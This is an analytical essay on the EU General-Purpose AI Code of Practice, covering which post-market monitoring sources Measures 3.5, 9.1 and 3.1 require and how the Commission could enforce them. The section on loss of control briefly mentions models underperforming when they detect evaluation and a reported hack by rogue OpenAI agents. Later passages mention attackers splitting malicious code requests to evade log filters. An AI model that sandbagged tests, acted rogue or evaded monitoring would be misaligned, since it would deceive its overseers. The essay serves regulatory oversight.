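# Information sources for monitoring systemic-risk AI models after release under the EU Code of Practice

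## Systemic-risk models, the Code and monitoring after release

The EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the Code) is a set of voluntary commitments for companies that develop general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The European Commission published it on 10 July 2025 to help these companies comply with the AI Act, the EU's law on artificial intelligence. One of the Code's three chapters applies only to the most capable models. A company that signs this chapter commits, among other things, to monitor these models after release for as long as it offers them on the EU market.

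Many parties hold the information needed to monitor a model after release. The developer has its own records, users know what went wrong for them, and outside testers know what they got the model to do. A company that has built the model into a product may see failures that the developer never sees. A signatory (a developer that has signed the Code) therefore needs to know which of these sources it must use and which are optional.

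### General-purpose models and systemic risk

The European Commission's *Article 3* defines a general-purpose AI model as one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and that others can build into many different products. A model that only reads X-rays would not qualify. The definition also excludes models that a developer uses purely for research or prototyping before release. The Act uses a separate term, "AI system", for the finished product that a person uses. The difference matters for monitoring because one model can be part of a chatbot, a bank's help desk and a programmer's editor at the same time.

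"Wide range" is vague, so the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, uses a rule of thumb. As the law firm Steptoe explains in *EU AI Act obligations for GPAI models now applicable*, the office counts a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 floating point operations (single steps of arithmetic) and it can generate language or turn text into images or video.

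A systemic-risk model is a general-purpose model that the Act treats as capable enough to cause large-scale harm across the EU. Article 51, which Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models* reproduces as it stood in July 2026, sets out two routes into the category. The first is to have "high-impact capabilities", meaning the model can do at least as much as the best general-purpose models so far. The law presumes these capabilities in any model whose training took more than 10^25 operations, a hundred times the AI Office's rule of thumb. The second is designation by the European Commission, either on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. In its advice on AI agents, the Commission notes that a model's autonomy and use of tools can determine whether it is designated.

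A systemic risk must meet three conditions. It must be specific to a model's high-impact capabilities. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, through the model's reach or its effects on health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale from the developer through the companies and people who use the model. An isolated error, such as a chatbot giving one customer a wrong refund, is not a systemic risk.

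The 10^25 threshold may no longer be sensible. The experts who chaired the drafting of the Code's safety chapter wrote it assuming that only 5 to 15 companies would fall under it. In a statement accompanying the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they warned that hundreds of models might pass the threshold within a few years. They urged the Commission to raise it, consider thresholds based on capability, or give developers a quick way to contest the presumption. A year later the threshold had not changed. If their forecast holds, developers whose models are far from the frontier will have the same duties as the leading laboratories unless they can get their models removed from the category.

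### The four duties in Article 55

Article 55(1) of the Act gives the developer of a systemic-risk model four duties, on top of those that apply to every general-purpose model:

- **Evaluate the model**, using standardised and up-to-date methods. This includes adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave.
- **Assess and mitigate systemic risks** at EU level, whether they come from developing the model, placing it on the market or using it.
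- **Track, document and report serious incidents**, along with possible remedies, to the AI Office and where appropriate to national authorities, "without undue delay".
- **Secure the model** and its physical infrastructure against cyber-attack.

The four obligations do not use the term "post-market monitoring", which the Act applies to the makers of AI systems. But they imply monitoring, because a developer can hardly assess the risks of a model's use without finding out how people use it, and it cannot report incidents that it never hears about. The article does not specify how much monitoring is enough or where to look, and the Code fills this gap.

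The Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to someone's health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights; or serious harm to property or the environment. The definition covers incidents in AI *systems*, but Article 55 places the duty to report them on the developer of the *model*. The developer must therefore track harm that may happen in a product that another company built and runs, and whose users may never have heard of the developer.

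The Code also uses the term "near miss" for a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but did not. Signatories need not report each near miss separately, but a near miss can be a reason to reassess a model. The report on a serious incident should include any pattern of near misses plausibly connected to it.

These duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025. Developers of models already on the market have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The Commission has been able to enforce the rules since 2 August 2026.

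### What the Code is and who has signed it

Thirteen independent experts wrote the Code with input from about 1,000 stakeholders, including AI developers, academics, civil society groups and member states, as PYMNTS reported in *EU Publishes Final AI Code of Practice to Guide Compliance*. Drafting took nine months and several versions. The transparency and copyright chapters apply to every developer of a general-purpose model, while the Safety and Security chapter applies only to developers of systemic-risk models. That chapter contains nearly all of the Code's material on monitoring.

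That chapter contains ten Commitments, which are divided into numbered Measures, the specific things a signatory undertakes to do. Measure 3.5 covers post-market monitoring, and Commitment 9 covers serious incidents. Signatories write two main documents. In the Framework, a signatory describes how it assesses and limits systemic risk across all its models, including the point at which it would judge a risk unacceptable. In the Model Report, it describes one model's risks and safeguards, explains to the AI Office why it considers the remaining risk acceptable, and states the conditions under which that reasoning would fail. The signatory normally has to deliver the Model Report by the time it releases the model, and must revise it if later events undermine the reasoning. Monitoring is one of the main ways a signatory would learn of such events.

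Signing the Code is voluntary. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that following the Code is an adequate way to show compliance with the Act. A developer that doesn't sign still has all four duties under Article 55 and must show the Commission by other means that it complies. Once European technical standards exist, developers will be able to rely on those instead.

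As of September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 companies that had signed the whole Code. The best known are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. The others are AI Studio Delta, Aleph Alpha, Almawave, Black Forest Labs, Bria AI, Cohere, Domyn, Dweve, Fastweb, LINAGORA, Open Hippo, Pleias, ServiceNow and WRITER. The safety chapter has no practical effect on a signatory without a systemic-risk model, and many of the smaller firms probably do not have one.

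xAI signed only the Code's Safety and Security chapter. It has to show by other means that it complies with the rules on transparency and copyright, but it has the same monitoring commitments as companies that signed the whole Code.

Meta refused to sign the Code. Its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, announced the decision in July 2025, citing legal uncertainties and measures that "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act", according to ITPro's *The second enforcement deadline for the EU AI Act is approaching*. Euronews (2025) reported the Commission's position that companies which do not sign can expect more scrutiny. Meta's refusal has become more significant since, because in October 2026 the company said that its new model, Muse Wonder, matched ChatGPT and Claude. Constantin (2026) noted in *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier* that Meta had not said whether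 it would publish the model's weights, the numerical parameters that anyone could then download and run. Article 55 would still apply to Meta if it did, because the article has no exception for open-weight models. DeepSeek and Alibaba, two of the large Chinese developers of such models, are not on the list of signatories either.

Even so, coverage is fairly good. Most of the relevant developers have signed the Code and are putting it into practice, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*.

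### Four risks that tests before release can miss

Signatories decide for themselves which systemic risks their models pose, but the Code requires all of them to assess four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. They must complete the assessment before the model goes on the market.

The Code requires signatories to add a safety margin in case that assessment is wrong. The margin must allow for capabilities that improve after the tests, testers who fail to draw out everything the model can do, and safeguards that people later get around. Tests can mislead in different ways for different risks.

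**Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.** The risk is that a model makes such weapons much easier to build or use, or makes an attack or accident much worse. Testers cannot let volunteers try to build or use real weapons, and some of the relevant knowledge is classified, so the Code's methods include "proxy evaluations", which use stand-in material. Even if a model does badly on the stand-in questions, someone with laboratory training might still get the one step they were missing by asking it small, innocent-looking questions over several months, and no test item would have resembled that conversation.

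**Loss of control** is the risk that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The Code's glossary gives an example of how testing might fail: a model may detect that it is under evaluation and underperform, so a clean result from such a model is very weak evidence of safety. The risk is no longer only theoretical. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, warned that incidents such as the hack of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, by rogue OpenAI agents are likely to recur. The Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic for details of recent incidents and about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

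**Cyber offence** covers help with large-scale, sophisticated attacks, for instance through automated discovery of software flaws. A developer might test its model against a fixed set of practice targets, with certain tools and a set amount of computing power. If an attacker connects the same model to better tools six months later and runs many copies at once, the test result no longer describes what the model can do for that attacker.

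The Code's definition of harmful manipulation covers the strategic distortion of what large populations or high-stakes decision-makers believe and do. It singles out long exchanges and people who cannot tell they are being influenced. An experiment with a few hundred volunteers who know they are in a study and leave after an hour reproduces neither condition. A campaign spread over thousands of accounts before an election would be visible only in real use, if at all.

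The earlier tests are still useful because they are the only evidence available when a company decides whether to release a model, and they can catch a dangerous ability before anyone outside the company has access to it. But they measure a model in a setting that the tester built, so the developer still has to find out what happens outside that setting.

### Post-market monitoring and its sources

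The Code's glossary defines post-market monitoring as the monitoring of a model from when the developer places it on the market until the developer retires it. "Placing on the market" means first supplying the model in the EU in the course of business, whether for payment or free. Post-market monitoring therefore excludes earlier use inside the company, though other parts of the Code also apply during development. The period ends when the developer stops offering the model. Use can stop the same day if the model runs only on the developer's servers, but copies of an open-weight model keep working on other people's machines long after the developer withdraws it.

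The definition of "model" is also broad, covering the different versions that together make up the risk, including the most advanced, those with few or no safeguards and those in wide use. A signatory that monitored only its flagship chatbot would miss part of what the definition covers.

The information can come from six directions:

- **Usage data**: the developer's records of what people and programs send to the model and what it returns, with account and technical details. EU data protection law limits what a developer may keep and examine.
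- **Users and affected people**, who can report what happened to them. Drug regulators have long experience with voluntary reports of this sort, and with their weaknesses.
- **Outside testers**: above all independent external evaluators, who have no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer, and also people who look for flaws in return for a reward (a "bug bounty").
- **Open sources**, such as public forums, social media, known malware and databases of AI incidents.
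- **Downstream companies**, which build the model into their own products or use such products in their work.
- **Other developers and regulators**, who may come across a threat before the developer does.

The Code requires signatories to monitor their models and to give independent external evaluators access to them, but it lists most other sources of information only as examples of how to monitor.

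## Which sources the Code requires and which it lists as examples

Three Measures in the Code determine where a signatory has to look for information about a model on the market. Measure 3.5 covers post-market monitoring, Measure 9.1 covers ways of finding out about serious incidents, and Measure 3.1 covers background information that is not specific to any one model. Each combines requirements with a list of examples, and readers can easily confuse the two.

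The official text of the chapter, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues), uses "will" for what a signatory undertakes to do and introduces optional methods with phrases like "examples are" and "such as". In Measure 3.5, it offers user feedback, dialogues with affected groups and information about breaches only as examples. *Global AI Governance Overview* (Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh, 2026) summarises the measure for companies as monitoring they "must" conduct and lists all three in brackets after it, so a compliance officer might well conclude that they are compulsory.

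### Measure 3.5 clause by clause

The Measure first requires signatories to "conduct appropriate post-market monitoring". This monitoring must provide information that helps them judge whether a systemic risk might have become unacceptable and whether they need to update their Model Report.

The chapter also makes monitoring part of the analysis that a signatory carries out for each systemic risk it has identified, so a programme that looks only for cyber-attacks does not meet the duty for harmful manipulation. Measure 1.2 requires the monitoring to be continuous, which rules out a single annual review. The Commission's guidelines on the Act similarly require developers to assess systemic risk throughout a model's lifecycle, and allow them to combine ongoing measures with more thorough ones at regular intervals. The relevant passage is reproduced in METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework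 (Draft)* (2025), a template from a non-profit that evaluates AI models.

Under the Code, the monitoring "will" gather information about the model's "capabilities, propensities, affordances, and/or effects". Capabilities are what the model can do, and propensities are what it tends to do, such as deceiving people. Affordances are what its surroundings allow it to do, for example through access to tools or a very large number of users. Effects are what happens in the world as a result. Because of the "and/or", a signatory could argue that information about capabilities alone is enough. That would be hard to reconcile with the purpose of the monitoring, since a company that never looked at effects would have little idea whether a risk had become unacceptable.

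If a signatory offers or uses AI systems built on its own model, its monitoring must "include" the model as part of those systems. OpenAI, for example, must monitor its model inside ChatGPT. This is a minimum requirement, because under the Code's glossary "including" introduces a minimum, and the glossary's definitions also cover other grammatical forms of a defined word. The clause covers only the signatory's own systems, so it does not apply to a bank's help desk that runs on the same model through paid access. The signatory may still need information about such uses to meet its general duty.

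Signatories must also give "an adequate number" of independent external evaluators adequate free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards. A signatory is exempt if the model counts as similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already been through the process. The exemption covers only evaluator access, so the signatory must still monitor the model.

The duty is weaker for forecasting. Signatories must estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of their models has reached, but they need only use "best efforts" to gather monitoring information for these estimates. CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation* reports that forecasting came up at the third meeting of the Signatory Taskforce, where signatories and the AI Office discuss how to apply the Code. METR's template applies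 a similar phrase, "to the best of our ability", to all post-market monitoring. A signatory that copied it would promise less than the Code requires, because the Code limits "best efforts" to the forecasts. METR warns that its template may not be fully compliant.

Finally, the monitoring must "take into account" eleven "exemplary methods". This is a duty to consider. In the Code's order, the methods are:

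1. collecting feedback from end users;
2. providing reporting channels, possibly anonymous ones;
3. providing forms for reporting incidents;
4. providing bug bounties;
5. setting up community evaluations and public leaderboards;
6. holding frequent dialogues with affected stakeholders;
7. watching software repositories, known malware, public forums and social media for patterns of use;
8. supporting scientific study of the model with academics, civil society, regulators or independent researchers;
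9. logging the model's inputs and outputs and analysing their metadata in ways that protect privacy;
10. collecting information about breaches of the model's use restrictions and the incidents that follow from them;
11. monitoring things that outsiders cannot see, such as hidden chains of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it answers).

The Code requires a signatory to monitor the model inside its own chatbot, but lists logging the model's inputs and outputs only as an example. A company can meet the requirement without keeping logs. An automated filter could check each exchange as it happens, count those that look like attempts to build a weapon, and store none of the text. User reports and a record of banned accounts would also help, but it is hard to see how a company could monitor a chatbot without examining the exchanges at all. In practice, a signatory with its own product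 must therefore analyze some usage data, but it can choose how much to examine and how long to keep it.

The AI Office seems to think usage data is important. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026) reports that, at the Taskforce's meeting on 17 July 2026, the Office presented ways that analysing a model's use after release can support monitoring and risk assessment. The presentation shows the regulator's preference but does not make logging a firm duty.

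### Measures 9.1 and 3.1

Measure 9.1 covers how signatories learn of serious incidents. It begins by again committing them to "consider" the eleven methods, here as ways of keeping track of incidents.

The Code then requires signatories to review further sources. It lists incident databases, research papers, social media and reports from the police or the press only as examples, so a signatory could skip police reports and read the press and incident databases instead, but it must still do the review. This is the closest the Code comes to requiring a signatory to look at what others publish about its model.

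Signatories must also help users, downstream companies and other third parties report serious incidents by telling them about direct channels for reporting to the signatory or to the authorities, "if available". This wording does not require a signatory to create a channel.

The AI Office has since launched a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a reporting channel for downstream companies, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. If the downstream channel accepts reports of serious incidents, a signatory can no longer say that it has no channel to refer those companies to.

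Measure 9.1 requires the signatory to help with reporting but does not require anyone else to report anything. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) explains that the AI Act does require companies that supply or use high-risk AI systems to report, but they report to national authorities. If a downstream company's product is not high-risk, the signatory largely depends on that company's goodwill to hear about an incident.

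The reason for setting all this up in advance is that information about the events leading to an incident is often scattered and may have been lost or overwritten by the time the signatory hears of the incident. The Code gives this reason in one of its recitals, the introductory paragraphs that explain its aims.

Measure 3.1 requires signatories to gather "model-independent" information about each systemic risk. A study of how criminal groups use chatbots in general would qualify. The signatory decides how broadly and deeply to search, as appropriate for the risk, "using methods such as":

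- web searches, including the systematic use of open sources;
- literature reviews;
- market analyses, for instance of what other models can do;
- reviews of training data;
- reviews of past incidents and incident databases;
- forecasts of general trends;
- interviews or panels with experts;
- interviews, surveys and consultations with lay people.

These are only examples, and the Measure does not add a duty to take the list into account. Measure 3.1 therefore lists searching open sources only as an example, as Measure 3.5 does with watching forums and social media.

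The table below shows the status of each source. "Example to consider" means the signatory must take the method into account but need not adopt it. "Example of a required review" means the signatory must review some outside sources, and the Code lists this one as an option.

| Source | Measure 3.5: monitoring | Measure 9.1: serious incidents | Measure 3.1: background information |
|---|---|---|---|
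| Model inside the signatory's own products | Firm duty | Not listed | Not listed |
| Independent external evaluators | Firm duty to give access, with an exemption | Not listed | Not listed |
| Logs and metadata | Example to consider | Example to consider | Not listed |
| Breaches of use restrictions | Example to consider | Example to consider | Not listed |
| Hidden chains of thought | Example to consider | Example to consider | Not listed |
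| End-user feedback | Example to consider | Example to consider | Example (lay surveys and interviews) |
| Reporting channels and incident forms | Example to consider | Example to consider; firm duty to tell people about available channels | Not listed |
| Bug bounties | Example to consider | Example to consider | Not listed |
| Community evaluations and leaderboards | Example to consider | Example to consider | Not listed |
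| Dialogue with affected stakeholders | Example to consider | Example to consider | Example (community consultations) |
| Forums, software repositories and known malware | Example to consider | Example to consider | Example (web searches) |
| Social media | Example to consider | Example of a required review | Example (web searches) |
| Joint research with outside scientists | Example to consider | Example to consider | Example (expert interviews) |
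| Research papers | Not listed | Example of a required review | Example (literature reviews) |
| Police and media reports | Not listed | Example of a required review | Example (web searches) |
| Incident databases | Not listed | Example of a required review | Example |
| Downstream companies | Not listed by name | Firm duty to tell them about available channels | Not listed |
| Other developers | Not listed | Only as "other third parties" | Example (market analyses of their models) |
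| Regulators | Example to consider, as research partners | Not listed | Not listed |
| Training data and trend forecasts | Not listed | Not listed | Examples |

None of the Code's eleven monitoring methods mentions downstream companies. One recital recognises the importance of cooperating with them, possibly through agreements to share information, but it creates no specific duty to collect anything from them.

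Measure 2.1 gives regulators a stronger position than their row shows. Under it, a signatory listing possible systemic risks must take into account relevant information from the AI Office, the Act's scientific panel and other initiatives that the AI Office has endorsed for this purpose.

### How much "take into account" demands

The Code does not define "take into account". The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a study of a different part of the chapter, suggests a way to interpret it. The study considers the ordinary meaning of the words, then the surrounding text, then the purpose. It also applies two general principles of EU law, proportionality and *effet utile* (a provision should have some practical effect).

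The same phrase appears elsewhere in the chapter. Under Measure 4.1, for example, a signatory deciding whether a risk is acceptable must take into account at least the information it has gathered. The natural reading is that the signatory can't ignore a bad test result, but that not every result is decisive. If the phrase has the same meaning in Measure 3.5, a signatory must seriously consider each of the eleven methods but may reject any of them.

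Under **the lenient reading**, a signatory reviews the list, chooses the monitoring that suits its model, and does not have to replace anything it leaves out.

The best argument for this reading is a comparison with Measure 6.2, on cybersecurity. Under that measure, a signatory that departs from certain listed protections must put in place an alternative that achieves the same objective and justify the change in its Model Report. Measure 3.5, on monitoring, contains neither requirement, although the drafters evidently knew how to write them. They also called the listed sources "examples", when they could have used "including" to introduce a compulsory minimum.

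Other parts of the text support this reading. Measures 3.2 to 3.4 require "at least state-of-the-art" methods for testing models and estimating risks, while Measure 3.5 requires only "appropriate" monitoring. Under the recitals, scrutiny should be proportionate to the risk. The recitals also favour recognising alternative means that a developer can show are more efficient and at least as safe.

Under the strict reading, a signatory should adopt each listed method unless it can show that the method is unsuitable for its model or that something else works equally well.

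The best argument that a method listed as an example can still be required rests on the word "appropriate". The glossary defines it as "suitable and necessary" for assessing or mitigating systemic risk, "whether through best practices, the state of the art" or something more innovative. Best practice is therefore the least that counts as appropriate. If only one practical method can detect a certain kind of harm, monitoring that omits it is not suitable for its purpose, even if the Code calls that method an example. A recital goes further, stating that appropriate measures will "often" require at least the state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk.

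The principle of *effet utile* also gives some support to the strict reading. Measure 5.1 lists safety mitigations only as examples, with no duty to take them into account. Measure 3.5 adds such a duty for its own list, which would be pointless if signatories could read the list and then disregard it.

The lenient side is more convincing on individual methods, because the text contains no presumption that every method applies, and Measure 6.2 shows what one would have looked like. A signatory may therefore leave out a bug bounty, or any other single method, as long as the rest of its monitoring gives it the information it needs on each systemic risk. But the strict side is right about the overall result, because monitoring is no longer appropriate if an omission leaves the signatory unable to see an important part of a risk. This also fits the recital on interpretation, which says that all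 Measures "shall be interpreted" in light of the aim of assessing and mitigating systemic risk.

The minimum will change over time because the glossary defines best practice as what developers of systemic-risk models accept as the best methods available at any given moment. These developers are a small group of companies, and they partly set their own minimum. If most of them come to accept that monitoring malware collections is the best way to detect certain cyber-attacks, a signatory that does not do it will fall below the minimum, even if the Code's text stays the same.

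For now, the minimum may be rather low. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the published safety frameworks of 12 developers. Nine scored 10% or less on having a documented process for identifying new kinds of risk, and ten scored 10% or less on explaining how such a discovery would change their risk management. xAI mentioned observing how people use its released models, but apparently only for risks it had already listed. The scores measure only what companies wrote down, so some companies may do more than their scores suggest. The scores also predate the Commission's power to enforce the rules. Best practice means the methods developers accept as best, which could be well above what the average developer does.

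METR's template suggests how cautious companies might respond. It takes the lenient reading, marking the Code's eleven example methods as not directly derived from a requirement, but still includes all of them in some form. This is probably sensible for a company with the resources, but it does not guarantee compliance. Measure 8.1, on responsibilities inside the company, lists arrangements that create a presumption of compliance, but Measure 3.5 has no equivalent.

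The AI Office could settle much of this by issuing guidance, since the Code requires signatories to interpret the chapter in line with the Office's guidance. The experts who drafted the chapter said in a statement published by the Future of Life Institute that they wanted the Office to issue such guidance on an ongoing basis.

### The records a signatory has to keep

A duty to consider something is hard to enforce without evidence that signatories did so. Measure 10.1 partly addresses this by requiring them to keep track of the processes, measures and "key decisions" in their systemic risk assessment, which by definition includes post-market monitoring. If they rely on a particular best practice, state-of-the-art method or more innovative one to comply with the Code, they must also keep track of their justification for choosing it. The records can be spread across emails, minutes and databases,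 as long as the signatory can compile them when the AI Office asks.

Signatories must justify the methods they rely on, but this duty does not expressly cover the methods they reject. A company would be wise to record why it has no bug bounty, even if a lenient reading of the Code would not require it. Deciding to do without a whole source of information is arguably a "key decision", and without a record the company will struggle to show that it considered the source at all. A page or two setting the eleven methods against each systemic risk, with a reason for every gap, would be enough.

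Measure 10.1 requires signatories to keep track of key decisions and provide that information to the AI Office on request, but the public does not see these records. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*, argues that developers make important safety choices, such as when to stop testing, without having to disclose them as decisions. This is only partly true for signatories, because the AI Office can ask for their records of key decisions.

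*Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, by the research organisation GovAI, describes a similar problem with biological risks, where there is limited visibility into how developers monitor, escalate and respond to new findings before and after release.

On 24 August 2026, the AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information, and those with systemic-risk models received additional questions about their Article 55 duties, as Mätzler reports. A signatory should be prepared to explain its choice of monitoring methods to a regulator.

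### A signatory with good logs, no bug bounty and no watch on forums

Suppose a signatory sells a chatbot and access to the model behind it. The signatory keeps privacy-preserving logs, runs automated filters over them, reads the model's hidden chains of thought and records breaches of its usage policy. It also gives independent evaluators the required access. But it offers no bug bounty, and none of its staff check forums, social media, software repositories or malware collections.

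Under Measure 3.5, the company meets the firm duties to monitor its own product and give evaluators access. It also meets the duty to consider other methods if it discussed them before settling on this arrangement and had reasons for rejecting them. The remaining question is then whether its monitoring as a whole is appropriate. If it never discussed the other methods, it has broken the duty to consider them, however good its logs are.

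The company can fairly easily defend not having a bug bounty, because evaluators with access to the least restricted version of the model look for many of the same flaws that bounty hunters would. A bounty would bring in more people and keep them looking for longer, but the company could reasonably decide that more testing of its own would achieve the same.

The lack of forum monitoring is a bigger problem. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes three kinds of information that monitoring uses in practice: how others integrate and use the model, how it is used within particular applications, and what impacts and incidents occur. The company's logs cover use well, at least in its own chatbot, but contain very little about impacts.

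In cyber offence, for example, an attacker might ask for a program in small pieces, from several accounts, and each request could look like ordinary coding work in the logs. The harmful program exists only once the attacker has assembled the pieces, and security researchers examining an infected computer may be the first to find it. If a forum user shares a prompt that gets past the model's safeguards, the company's filters may miss it for the same reason the safeguards did. In a manipulation campaign, the logs might show someone drafting political messages, but not the thousands of fake accounts that post them.

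The company complies with Measure 3.5 on the lenient reading if it considered the methods properly. On the strict reading, it complies only if it gets the same information another way, for instance by buying threat reports from a security firm. The strict reading is better here because the gap affects the company's view of two of the four risks that every signatory must assess. Cost would be a weak excuse for a large developer, since proportionality in the Code depends mainly on the size of the risk. Smaller companies, however, may qualify for simplified ways to comply and can ask the AI Office for help.

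The company more clearly fails Measure 9.1 if its staff read only its own records, because the Measure requires it to review sources beyond the eleven methods. It does not have to start with forums, and regularly checking news reports, research papers and incident databases would probably meet this duty even if it still ignored social media. The company must also tell its users and business customers where they can report a serious incident, which may require only a visible link and a line in its customer documentation. The lack of a bug bounty hardly matters for this Measure, because bounty hunters look for flaws in the model rather than for people it has harmed.

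So a company could have a reasonable case that it complies with Measure 3.5 and still clearly breach Measure 9.1, and the breach would be much easier to fix than any shortfall under Measure 3.5.

The answer under Measure 3.5 would change if the company released the model's weights. It would then have logs for copies running on its own servers but not for copies other people had downloaded. Forums, software repositories and malware collections would be among the few places where it could learn how people were using the downloaded copies. Monitoring that ignored these sources could hardly count as appropriate, even on the lenient reading.

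## What follows in law if a signatory leaves a source out

Breaking the Code is not illegal in itself. A signatory whose staff read only the company's own records has broken a voluntary commitment under Measure 9.1, but the Commission cannot fine it for that alone. The Commission can fine the company if the same omission also breaches the AI Act, or if the company fails to cooperate when the Commission looks into it. The main legal question is therefore how a broken commitment becomes evidence that the company breached the Act.

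### From the Code to Article 55

Article 55(1) sets four binding duties for every developer of a systemic-risk model. Under Article 55(2), a developer may rely on a code of practice to show that it meets these duties until a European harmonised standard is available. Article 56 sets out how such codes are drawn up and who assesses them.

A signatory can use the Code to show that it meets Article 55. If it follows Measure 3.5, it can cite that when the AI Office asks how it assesses the risks of a model in use. If it leaves out something the Measure requires, such as access for independent evaluators, it can no longer rely on the Code on that point and has to show compliance in some other way. A signatory that rejects an optional method for good reasons can still rely on the Code.

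Some commentary goes further and credits signatories with a "presumption of conformity", a term from EU product law meaning that a company counts as compliant until an authority proves otherwise. Article 55(2) grants this presumption only to developers that comply with a harmonised standard, and only as far as the standard covers the duty in question. The Code itself states that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance. In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council confirmed in a recital of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, that codes of practice have "limited legal effect" and "do not grant a presumption of conformity".

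The commentary is therefore wrong, though signing still brings advantages. When the Code came out, the Commission promised signatories less administrative burden and more legal certainty than if they proved compliance in other ways, according to the Commission page reproduced in Sidley's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The Commission's guidelines on the Act add that it will focus on whether signatories adhere to the Code. This helps a company that keeps its commitments, but it also means that the Office will look first at any firm duty a signatory has dropped.

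### The adequacy assessment and the 2026 amendment

A developer can rely on the Code because the Commission and the AI Board assessed it in the summer of 2025 and found that it adequately covers the obligations in Articles 53 and 55. They did not assess any company's compliance with the Code, so a signatory can cite the assessment when critics say the Code requires too little, but not when it is accused of doing less than the Code requires.

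The 2026 amendment rewrote Article 56(6), the paragraph on these assessments. The Commission now decides whether a code covers the obligations, taking "utmost account" of the Board's opinion, and must publish the result. Together with the Board, it must keep evaluating whether participants achieve the code's objectives, so a finding that a code is adequate may not be permanent. The amendment removed the Commission's power to approve a code through an implementing act, which is a binding legal instrument. The European Parliament and Council considered such approval unnecessary because codes have little legal effect.

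The amendment did not change Article 55, the articles on the Commission's powers over model developers (91 to 93) or the article on fines (101). Article 55(2) therefore still refers to an "approved" code, although the Commission can no longer approve one in the old way. The recital suggests that developers may rely on any code assessed as adequate, which is the sensible reading. But it cites Article 54(2), on authorised representatives, when the intended reference must be Article 55(2). I do not expect a signatory to lose a case over these drafting problems.

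### Companies that have not signed, and small companies

A developer that has not signed must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance" for the Commission to assess. In its guidelines, the Commission suggests a gap analysis, in which the company compares its own measures with those in the Code. The Commission also warns that non-signatories may receive more requests for information and access to models, because the AI Office will know less about how they work.

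Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model developers, describes the Office's expectation as signing the Code or "complying with its three chapters another way". This overstates the legal requirement, since a non-signatory has to comply with the Act and not with the chapters, but it is probably right about how officials will approach a non-signatory.

If Meta, which has not signed the Code, did not monitor public forums for misuse of a systemic-risk model, it would not breach the Code's duty to consider that method. It would have more freedom than a signatory in how it monitors, but it would have to explain, without relying on the Code, why its monitoring is good enough to assess systemic risk. Anyone reading that explanation would probably check it against the Code's list of eleven methods.

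The Code lets small and medium-sized enterprises (fewer than 250 staff) and "small mid-caps" (fewer than 750) comply in simplified ways, such as putting less detail in their Model Reports, provided that they also stay below certain financial limits. The 2026 amendment wrote both categories into the Act but did not extend the relief to fines for developers of general-purpose models. The maximum fine for these developers is the higher of a percentage of turnover and a fixed sum, whatever the company's size. For most other breaches of the Act, a small company's maximum fine is the lower of the two.

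### The Commission's powers, applied to a missing channel

The European Commission holds the formal powers, and the AI Office exercises them. The Commission describes "technical compliance dialogues" with developers as its first tool of choice and keeps the formal powers for cases where dialogue is not enough.

If a signatory keeps good logs but its staff never look at public sources, officials might ask in a dialogue how it would find out that people were sharing a working attack on its safeguards. If the signatory agreed to review incident databases and news reports regularly, officials would probably not pursue the matter further.

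If the company refused, the Commission could use Article 91 of the AI Act to request documents and other information needed to assess compliance. The most useful thing to request would be the company's record of key decisions, including any reasons for not using public sources. The company must answer. Its lawyers may reply on its behalf, but under Article 91 the company remains "fully responsible" if the reply is incomplete, incorrect or misleading.

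According to the European Commission's *Article 92*, the Commission can also evaluate a model to assess compliance or investigate systemic risks, appoint independent experts to do the work, and request access to the model, including its source code. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the details. It entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. Access can include the model's weights and everything the developer's employees can reach. The Commission can also require the developer to switch off logging that would record what the evaluators do. When it judges whether an expert is independent, it must consider the expert's contracts with developers over at least the previous 12 months.

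An evaluation examines the model, so it could provide only indirect evidence that nobody at the company reads forums. For example, if the evaluators got past the safeguards with a prompt that had been public for three months, the company would find it hard to defend its monitoring as appropriate.

It is not obvious that the Commission could use Article 93 to order a company to monitor a source it had left out, such as a forum. The Commission may request measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54, but Article 93 does not mention Article 55. This looks like a drafting slip, but the 2026 amendment did not correct it. The Commission may also require a developer to mitigate a risk if an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk. Finally, it may restrict, withdraw or recall the model, but a recall would be far out of proportion to the omission of a forum unless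 the company had missed something very dangerous there.

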